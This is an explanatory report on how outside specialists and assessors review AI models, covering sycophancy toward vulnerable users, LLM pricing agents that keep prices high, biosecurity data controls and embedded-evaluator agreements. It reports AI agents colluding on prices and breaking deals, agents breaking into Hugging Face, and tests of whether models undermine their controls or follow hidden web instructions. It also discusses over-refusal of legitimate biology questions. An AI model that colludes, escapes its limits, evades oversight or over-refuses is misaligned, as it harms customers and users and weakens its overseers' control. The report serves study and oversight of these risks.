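OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm spread across several conversations, and by 52% in tests involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, so it is unclear how often the model still fails. It rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could lead the model to treat a healthy user as dangerous.

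OpenAI uses the summaries only for rare, serious risks and keeps them for a limited time. This protects privacy, but the summaries would not cover a user who slowly becomes convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him, unless he also seemed likely to hurt himself or someone else. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate long mental-health conversations. A court has combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California.

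### A harm to one user in 10,000

Specialists can find problems that are too rare to show up in a trial with ordinary users. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 of those 500 million people.

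Suppose a model strengthens a delusion in one of every 10,000 users each week, and an update raises this to two. The added risk to each user is tiny, but with 500 million weekly users, the update would harm another 50,000 people a week.

In an A/B test with 10,000 users on each version, the developer should expect about one case with the old version and two with the new one. In about 39% of such tests, the new version will, by chance, produce no more cases than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance, the developer would need about 235,000 users on each version. It would also need someone to find each case among millions of ordinary messages.

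Suppose clinicians write 1,000 test conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Among the 350,000 real users who show these signs, the old version of the model harms 50,000, or one in seven, and the new version harms two in seven. If the test conversations are realistic, the old version will fail about 143 of them and the new one about 286, a difference that is easy to see. The test reveals the problem because the clinicians know which conversations to write, so it is only as good as their judgement of what such users actually say.

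### Software that learns to keep prices high

Economics has a similar problem with pricing agents, programs that set prices for a seller. Competing shops that agree to keep prices high are breaking the law in many countries. Two pricing agents might arrive at similarly high prices without any agreement, and without either owner wanting them to.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by its own copy of the model. They gave each agent its costs and instructed it to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Each agent could leave notes for itself but could communicate with its rival only through prices.

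The researchers calculated sales with a standard formula. Leaving aside changes of currency, each seller has a weight w = e^(4 × (2 − price)), and the first seller's sales are 100 × w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each item costs 1 to make. If the sellers compete, they both end up charging 1.47, because neither can then earn more by changing only its own price. If one company owned both, it would charge 1.92.

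When both sellers charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 a round. A seller that drops to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 40.8, and its rival's profit falls to about 22.2. The rival will probably cut its price too, and competition normally pushes both prices down in this way. Sellers can keep prices high only if each expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from a price cut.

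GPT-4 agents kept prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected by how much. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more goods. To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid a price war was at least part of the cause.

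Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and its agents charged an average of 1.79, 22% above the competitive price. Questioning a model would not have revealed the problem, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it answered that it would not.

The effect depends on the other participants in the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar market with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent patient if they had instructed it to maximise profit over a long period.

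| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older kind of learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
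| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The jump with three sellers shows that adding a competitor does not always help customers. Keppo and colleagues found that impatient agents charged less, as economic theory predicts. Fish and colleagues had tried something similar at the suggestion of an economist who studies collusion. They told GPT-4 agents that profit now was better than profit later, but this made almost no difference to prices. The models and instructions differed, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that economic theory is useful for deciding what to test, but that the tests still need to be run.

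Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, examined a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition there should be fierce, and most older pricing programs ended up setting prices close to cost, although some needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. Language-model agents that set a price every round, with a full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced each other. When agents instead received a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, competition between them pushed prices down towards cost.

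In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high and the other learned to price just below it, so both prices stayed well above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities can't judge pricing agents from their instructions and underlying models alone, because the seller's setup also matters. This limits what a specialist can learn from a checkpoint, since high prices, unlike a weakness in a cipher, depend on the seller's choices and the rival agents as well as the model. An economist can test the most common arrangements before release, but somebody also has to watch real markets afterwards.

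All these markets were simulations, and Keppo and colleagues note that companies have used language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. They cite a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. Evidence about newer pricing software may follow, since Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

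Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. The models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon undercut it. Members of human cartels often cheat in this way too. The cheating helps customers, but a developer can't rely on its model to break such agreements.

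### Manipulation, fraud and jobs

Market manipulation means moving a price by deception, for instance by spreading a false rumour about a company after betting that its shares will fall. Because this partly depends on persuasion, a psychologist and an economist would need to review it together. The psychologist could judge whether people would believe the rumour, and the economist could estimate how many would have to believe it for the price to move.

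Trading programs can also distort a market without spreading rumours. Fish and colleagues cite research in which trading algorithms learned to keep speculators' profits above the competitive level, and they found something similar in their own auction experiment. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have driven the bids up to its full value. The agents often bid well below that when their instructions stressed that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more auctions. A government that auctions electricity contracts or radio frequencies to such bidders would lose that money.

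The usual measure of uplift can miss most of the danger from fraud. Suppose a scam earns $1,000 from each victim, and paying someone to write to each target costs $5. The scam makes money only if more than one target in 200 pays. If a model cuts the cost to five cents, the scam breaks even at one in 20,000. If the model is no more convincing than the person it replaces, a test that counts how many people fall for each message would show no uplift, even though some scams that used to lose money would now be profitable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers has so far limited scams and personalised influence campaigns. A fraud investigator and an economist could together estimate these costs, including the cost of moving stolen money, which a model may do little to reduce.

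Job disruption differs from the other economic harms because it usually happens when a model works as intended. A company that replaces its translators with a model hasn't misused it. An economist can forecast which workers are at risk and a government can prepare to help them, but the developer has no dangerous answer to remove. The subject belongs in a review of social effects because reviewers looking for misuse couldn't act on it.

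### What economists do now and what misuse review would need

Economic research that uses developers' own data tends to describe how people use models. Examples include *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a 2025 paper cited by Fish and colleagues, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* drew on millions of conversations with Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote it. Such research is useful for studying jobs, but it requires a model that many people already use. Economists have also had some part in looking for dangers, since OpenAI included economics among the fields it wanted for its outside red-teaming network.

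In misuse review, psychologists and economists would face different questions, some of which they could answer before a model had any users. To test pricing, an economist would put copies of a checkpoint into a simulated market with each other, older pricing software and other companies' models. She would vary the number of sellers, what they could see and how often they changed their prices, then compare the resulting prices with the competitive price. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues took more than 2,000 hours of computing, which is a lot for a university department but little for a company that trains large models.

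If prices stayed high, the developer could warn business customers or supply pricing instructions that discourage collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini's behaviour. But a seller who profits from high prices could delete the instructions, and an honest seller might change the wording without realising that it mattered.

Outside economists already do much of this work on finished models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported the research by Fish and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 about two months after its release, when any shop could already have been using it to set prices.

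## What specialists do at each stage of building a model

Economists who test a finished model can warn people about it but can't change how its developer built it. Specialists in some other fields, above all biology, can influence a model earlier, starting when its developer chooses the training data.

### Choosing the data

Leaving material out of the training data makes a model safer only if that material would have given it a dangerous ability. The clearest evidence comes from models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, which learns from DNA, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would survive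 and multiply.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites both results to support a plan to sort biological data into five biosecurity data levels. The level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data, and higher levels bring stricter controls.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to all |
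| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with records of who uses the data and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Only for people with accredited identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Only for approved uses |
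| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Only after screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing system that holds the data, and staff would check the results before anything left. Hospitals and health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

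The scientist leading a project would choose the level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple official tool. A committee at the institution or in the region would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board above the committees. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which most American research policies don't cover.

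Bloomfield and colleagues want these rules to leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise existing dual-use policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase in their own definitions of levels 1 to 4. They present the levels as a first draft and expect the board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until the board does this, two competent biologists could put the same dataset at different levels.

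A bigger difficulty is that someone can put the missing knowledge back. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Other scientists did something similar with an earlier open DNA model within weeks of its release. Excluding data therefore works only as long as the data is hard to get, which is a good reason to control it at the source. But the plan covers only new data, and its restrictions would lift during a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

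The levels are also based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can predict more dangerous traits this way, level 1 data will need tighter control.

Data selection contributes less to the safety of general-purpose models. OpenAI used automated filters to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from GPT-4o's training data. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, says that most effective testing and protection happens after the first training, because filters can't deal with harms that depend on context. Persuasion is especially hard to filter out because a model can learn it from novels, advertisements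 and ordinary arguments. A cryptographer also couldn't remove published attacks without removing what designers study to make ciphers stronger.

### From a worry to a list of abilities

Before anyone can test a model, someone has to decide what to test. "Could it help with a biological weapon?" is too vague, because one tester might ask about buying equipment and another about altering a virus. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, show how biologists can make the question more precise. Their method, with one ability as an example, runs roughly as follows:

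1. Begin with a kind of research that biologists already treat as risky, such as work that makes a vaccine less effective.
2. Describe what a model would have to do to bring about that result. In this case, it would have to design a form of a virus that existing immunity fails to stop.
3. Choose a test that suits the model. A chatbot can answer a bank of questions, but a model that handles only genetic sequences needs a computational task.
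4. Decide in advance which score is unacceptable and what the developer will do if a model reaches it.

The full list appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The list covers the same seven categories of experiment that Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote for generative AI, but Pannu and colleagues stayed within biology and named abilities that a given model either has or lacks. When the later paper appeared in 2025, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of these abilities, the one in the example.

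The 2024 version also works from the other direction, starting with the obstacles that stop people from misusing biology, which a US National Academies panel listed in 2018, before the recent advances in AI. They include getting a virus built from synthetic DNA to function and engineering complicated traits. For each obstacle, Pannu and colleagues asked which AI developments might help someone overcome it. This is probably the more useful exercise for assessing a chatbot, since users are likely to ask for help where they are stuck.

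Pannu and colleagues would test for abilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens, because nobody can predict which one an attacker will choose. The data levels, which some of the same people helped to write, still sort material partly by virus family. That is practical because a scientist with a dataset knows which virus it describes. A list of viruses is too narrow for testing a chatbot, because the tester can't know what the next user will ask about.

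They would also test first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, and leave smaller accidents and attacks for later. Laboratory-safety experts, by contrast, traditionally pay most attention to common mishaps. Starting with pandemics is reasonable when few qualified testers are available, as long as the developer remembers that the other dangers are still untested.

Even a precisely defined ability can be hard to measure. To find out whether a model's design for a virus works, someone would have to make the virus, and an accident could then cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, in which a model does a similar but harmless task. Specialists have to judge whether success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

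The method would work in other fields too. A fraud investigator could list what a model would have to do at each stage of a romance scam: keep a false life story consistent for six weeks, detect when the victim becomes suspicious, and choose the moment to ask for money. Actors playing victims could then test each ability separately. The developer would learn much more from these tests than from a single persuasion score.

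### Testing checkpoints and deciding what to refuse

After pretraining, a model is awkward for specialists to use because it has learned to continue text, not to answer questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, outside experts struggled to get the pretrained version of GPT-4 to show worrying behaviour. OpenAI instead concentrated on a version with enough post-training to follow instructions, and used automated tests to compare checkpoints during training.

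Specialists write the questions for automated tests and decide which answers count as dangerous. Pannu and colleagues reviewed what 12 developers had published about this by March 2024. At Google DeepMind, testers asked a model 50 hostile questions on each of three subjects (biological, radiological and nuclear risks), and experts in those subjects assessed the answers. Biosecurity experts helped OpenAI write research tasks for the five stages of creating a biological threat. Six of the 12 developers had published nothing about how they tested for biological risks.

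Expert graders matter because they can spot a single mistake that makes a long, confident answer useless, or a single correct detail that makes an otherwise bad answer dangerous. Once specialists have graded enough answers, a developer can use another model to grade later ones while the specialists check a sample.

In 2024, OpenAI used free exploration of GPT-4o to help develop such tests. Between March and June, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model in four phases. Ten people tested early checkpoints in the first phase. Another 30 took part in the second, after OpenAI had added some safeguards, and 65 worked in each of the last two, which reached the final candidates for release. OpenAI turned problems the testers found into measurements, which it used to judge its fixes.

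In rare cases, GPT-4o's speech imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and carries on in a voice like the tester's. Scammers could use that ability, though here it appeared by accident. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few approved voices and added a second program to cut off speech in any other voice. In OpenAI's own tests, the second program caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. A fixed list of test questions would have missed the problem unless its writer had already thought of voice imitation.

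Advice on refusals has to address both harmful requests that the model answers and legitimate ones that it refuses. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify a speaker from their voice, but still to name the source of a famous quotation read aloud. After further training, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% and correct answers from 70% to 83%, so the model was still wrong on about one in six of the requests it should have answered. For a dual-use subject, a specialist can tell the developer which questions professionals routinely ask, so that training does not teach the model to refuse them.

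Some newer refusals depend on the user as well as the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This partly addresses Wybitul's point that the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It also gives specialists the new task of working out which patterns of questions suggest a criminal and which suggest a student.

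### From the GPT-4 panel to a standing network

OpenAI had outside experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to the company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Its panel for GPT-4 became the early template for specialist review of a general-purpose system. OpenAI began recruiting the panel in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training and about seven months before its release. The main fields of the more than 50 experts included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, law, education and healthcare, but not psychology or cryptography.

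The panel worked in rounds. OpenAI guessed which subjects were riskiest, the experts tested those, and the company changed the list based on their findings. As OpenAI added safeguards, it asked the experts to test again. Before the safeguards were added, the experts and OpenAI's staff found that the model could help people find sellers of illegal goods and plan attacks. Many risks remained at release, and OpenAI did not claim that the exercise was comprehensive.

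OpenAI also acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and had advanced degrees or industry experience. It thought its approach therefore probably gave more weight to dangers that academics and AI firms already worried about. Evans saw the same weakness in research oversight, and adding more people from the same circles would not fix it.

A panel for one model also disbands afterwards, so the developer has to find and brief new people for the next model. OpenAI opened its standing network in 2023 to avoid this, and invited psychologists and economists as well as biologists to join. OpenAI chose the members and decided whom to ask about each model. It paid them for the work and let them discuss methods and findings with one another between projects. Many had to sign confidentiality agreements, some with no end date.

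Members of the network could give as little as five hours a year. That is enough time for an economist to say which markets worry her, but not to build a simulated market, run it and interpret the prices. A footnote to GPT-4o's system card lists the fields that the model's testers reported, and these match the call for members almost word for word, so OpenAI probably drew on the network. If so, psychologists and economists may have been among the ten people who saw the earliest checkpoints, though most testers joined later.

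### Current practice

Anthropic's recent work on biology is an advanced example of testing during training. According to *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, the company generally tests several checkpoints, then bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training. The evidence comes from automated tests, uplift trials and outside experts, some of whom receive versions without refusal training. Anthropic's staff run most of the tests. Its subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and a designated officer makes the decision.

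Earlier models went through a similar process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying it tested two partly trained copies of that model, as well as the final one, for dangerous capabilities.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how a model compares with specialists. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading experts the team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, mainly because it was weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. But the company called this judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace such experts in a few areas. Only people who know what those experts do could make this judgement, and they could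 easily disagree.

The result affected who could use the model. When Fable 5 detects a question about advanced biology, an older and weaker model answers instead, while approved researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5's full abilities in biology. Anthropic admits that, to launch sooner, it designed the detectors to catch as much as possible and put off making them more precise. Ordinary biologists will sometimes get the weaker model unnecessarily, and their complaints could help Anthropic refine which questions trigger the switch.

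Developers also act when specialists can't reach a firm conclusion. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, after uplift trials and expert red-teaming, it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). For chemistry, the number of specialists can be very small. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two experts in defence against chemical weapons, who found the model a useful aid but saw no new insights from it. Two people can notice an obvious danger, but if they don't find one, that is weak evidence that none exists.

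OpenAI's newest checks before internal use concern the model's own behaviour more than any outside field. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company required Astra models to pass tests of whether they respect limits before staff could use them widely as coding agents. It also encrypted the checkpoints and set up monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the work. To test whether the model's refusals can be bypassed, OpenAI relies heavily on other AI models that generate attacks involving biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the attacks in each test came from a model not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar tricks. Automated attackers can try far more wordings than a person, but specialists still have to define which answers would help someone do harm.

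Outside organisations often join late in a model's development. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, had only four working days with Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR tested Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research, and the security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and documents could misdirect Astra. These organisations specialise in different areas, so a developer that hires only one does not get a review of every field.

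Governments test models as well. Anthropic lists red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its tests for serious biological risks. For another model, it also lists testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's own tasks cover cybersecurity, autonomous action, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report also includes data on how many people use AI for emotional support, but this data doesn't measure a model's ability to manipulate them.

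A government can also use secret information about weapons programmes and attackers, which a company cannot get by hiring academics. In October 2024, the White House directed the Department of Defense to develop classified tests of whether AI models could create or worsen biological threats, as Pannu and colleagues note. But officials may be able to tell a developer that an answer is dangerous but not why, which leaves the developer with less information to use in fixing the model.

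### Five ways to organise specialists

Developers can combine these arrangements, except for the embedded assessors that Anthropic recently began using. The table also includes the advisory council, which gives general advice and doesn't necessarily test models. The scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does this for a treaty, and clinicians have done similar work for ChatGPT.

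| Arrangement | Who chooses the specialists | When they start | What they produce | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panel | The developer | For GPT-4, after the first training | Examples of harm and advice on risks | Many, including economics |
| Standing network | The developer, for each project | At various stages, sometimes with early checkpoints | Examples that staff can turn into tests | Very broad, including psychology, economics and hidden messages |
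| Advisory council | Usually the organisation that wants advice | Before testing, or between models | Definitions, priorities and policy advice | Those the council was set up to cover |
| Outside laboratory | The developer picks the laboratory, which picks its staff | Often days before release | Measurements and sometimes a public report | Usually one speciality |
| Government partner | The government body | Usually before release, by agreement | Results for the developer, some of them secret | Mainly cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and autonomous action |

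A standing network is the best of the five for finding unexpected problems, because it covers the most fields and its members can spend a few hours with a model early on. An outside laboratory is better once someone has identified the danger and the developer needs a careful measurement. The two would work well in sequence. For example, the network's economist could spot a risk in electricity auctions, and a university laboratory could then spend a month studying it. For this to work, the economist would have to see a checkpoint well before the final week.

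### Which fields come early and which come late

Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity get the most regular attention during training because developers have thresholds for these subjects. Developers test checkpoints against the thresholds and sometimes bring in specialists before the model is finished. They also test during development whether a model can act alone or speed up AI research, though AI researchers usually run these tests.

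Psychologists generally get involved later. Some have joined OpenAI's outside testers, but clinicians did their largest known work on ChatGPT when hundreds of millions of people were already using it. Before release, Anthropic does test how its models respond to people in distress, and it lists mental health among the subjects of those tests for Claude Opus 4.8. But a developer may find a problem before release and still be too late to retrain the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It mostly dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its chat service, and put off correcting the problem in training until future models.

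Economists and cryptographers are usually the last specialists to get involved in a model's development. Economists were on the GPT-4 panel, but the main studies of price-fixing by AI agents used models that anyone could already buy or download. Cryptographers have mostly checked attacks after a model produced them, while routine security tests look for flaws in software.

One reason for this order is that the developer has agreed in advance to the consequences of a bad result in biology. Other fields can have such thresholds too. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's powers of persuasion as borderline medium, and its rules at the time barred the release of any model that scored above medium after safeguards. An economist could propose a similar threshold for pricing. For instance, if copies of a checkpoint kept prices more than 10% above the competitive level in a simulated market, the developer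 would have to call her in before continuing post-training.

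## Access, independence and the power to stop a release

A rule that requires a developer to bring in an economist doesn't by itself determine what she can do. She might have access to the developer's internal material, freedom from the developer's influence, the right to publish her findings, or authority over the release decision. Reviewers often get only some of these.

### Four things a reviewer may have

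METR (2026) had good access but limited freedom to publish when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning text. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the report, so readers at least know that the company could have asked for changes.

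The economists Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, built their pricing agents on a model that anyone can download, so they could run and publish the work without asking the model's developer. They did not see how the developer had trained the model and had no say in its release.

A reviewer can also be free to withhold a verdict without having the power to stop a release. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or sabotage their work. *Scheming research*, its list of evaluations, records that in February 2026 the group declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released anyway.

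Government evaluators have the same weakness. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its external red-teaming confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. The institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for income, but OpenAI still decided when to release the model.

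The people with authority over a release are often not independent of the developer. Anthropic employs the officer who makes the final judgement on its models' dangers, and OpenAI employed the managers who overruled GPT-4o's testers.

### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company and sees some of its internal material. The idea became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge, promising "employee-like access".

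That month, Anthropic announced its first partnership, with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. According to NPR, they would have access similar to an employee's. The two companies' press releases about the assessment did not mention that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses.

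On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or to whom they would report. A company could therefore meet its commitment even if the evaluator's investigation was brief.

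OpenAI had published its own preferences a week earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the developer should have time to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal for software flaws, since an early report can help attackers. It also gives the developer some control over when the public hears bad news, so the length of the delay matters.

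### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what people intend. One part concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
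| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
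| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI described the access as deep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord.

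Two of the assessors have published unusually detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will see a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

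Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters for dual-use review because a dangerous ability may appear first in a model that only the developer's staff can use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

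Apollo Research has similar rights. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, data and training results. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement.

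That right is valuable but limited. If Apollo writes that OpenAI withheld the records of one training run, readers will know that its conclusion has a gap, but not whether the missing records were harmless. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI safety group Nightingale warned in December that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

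### Conversations with staff

An assessor who reads only documents learns mostly what someone chose to write down. Employees can tell her which test everyone distrusts or which result surprised the team. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

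OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information that relies on an employee's account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

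Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarming test result. If Apollo finds the result in the records, it can publish the finding. If the only evidence is her account, OpenAI can keep the substance private by declining to confirm it. Some such rule makes sense, because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But this one lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an allegation about itself. A neutral person who heard both accounts could deal with the risk of error without giving OpenAI that choice.

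Employees may also be reluctant to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had all been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

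Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed his account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts of the dismissals could both be partly true, since an employee who shares too much with an evaluator may break a legitimate confidentiality rule. The public statements don't show what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI treated similar cases the same way. Whatever happened, if other employees can't tell how much cooperation is permitted, their safest choice is to say little, and an assessor will learn less from the interviews she is allowed to hold.

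### Whether the terms meet the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements and asked why, when Altman had already promised much more. Von Arx notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge, partly because none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

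Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over who takes part and what they see. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. The article also points out that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote.

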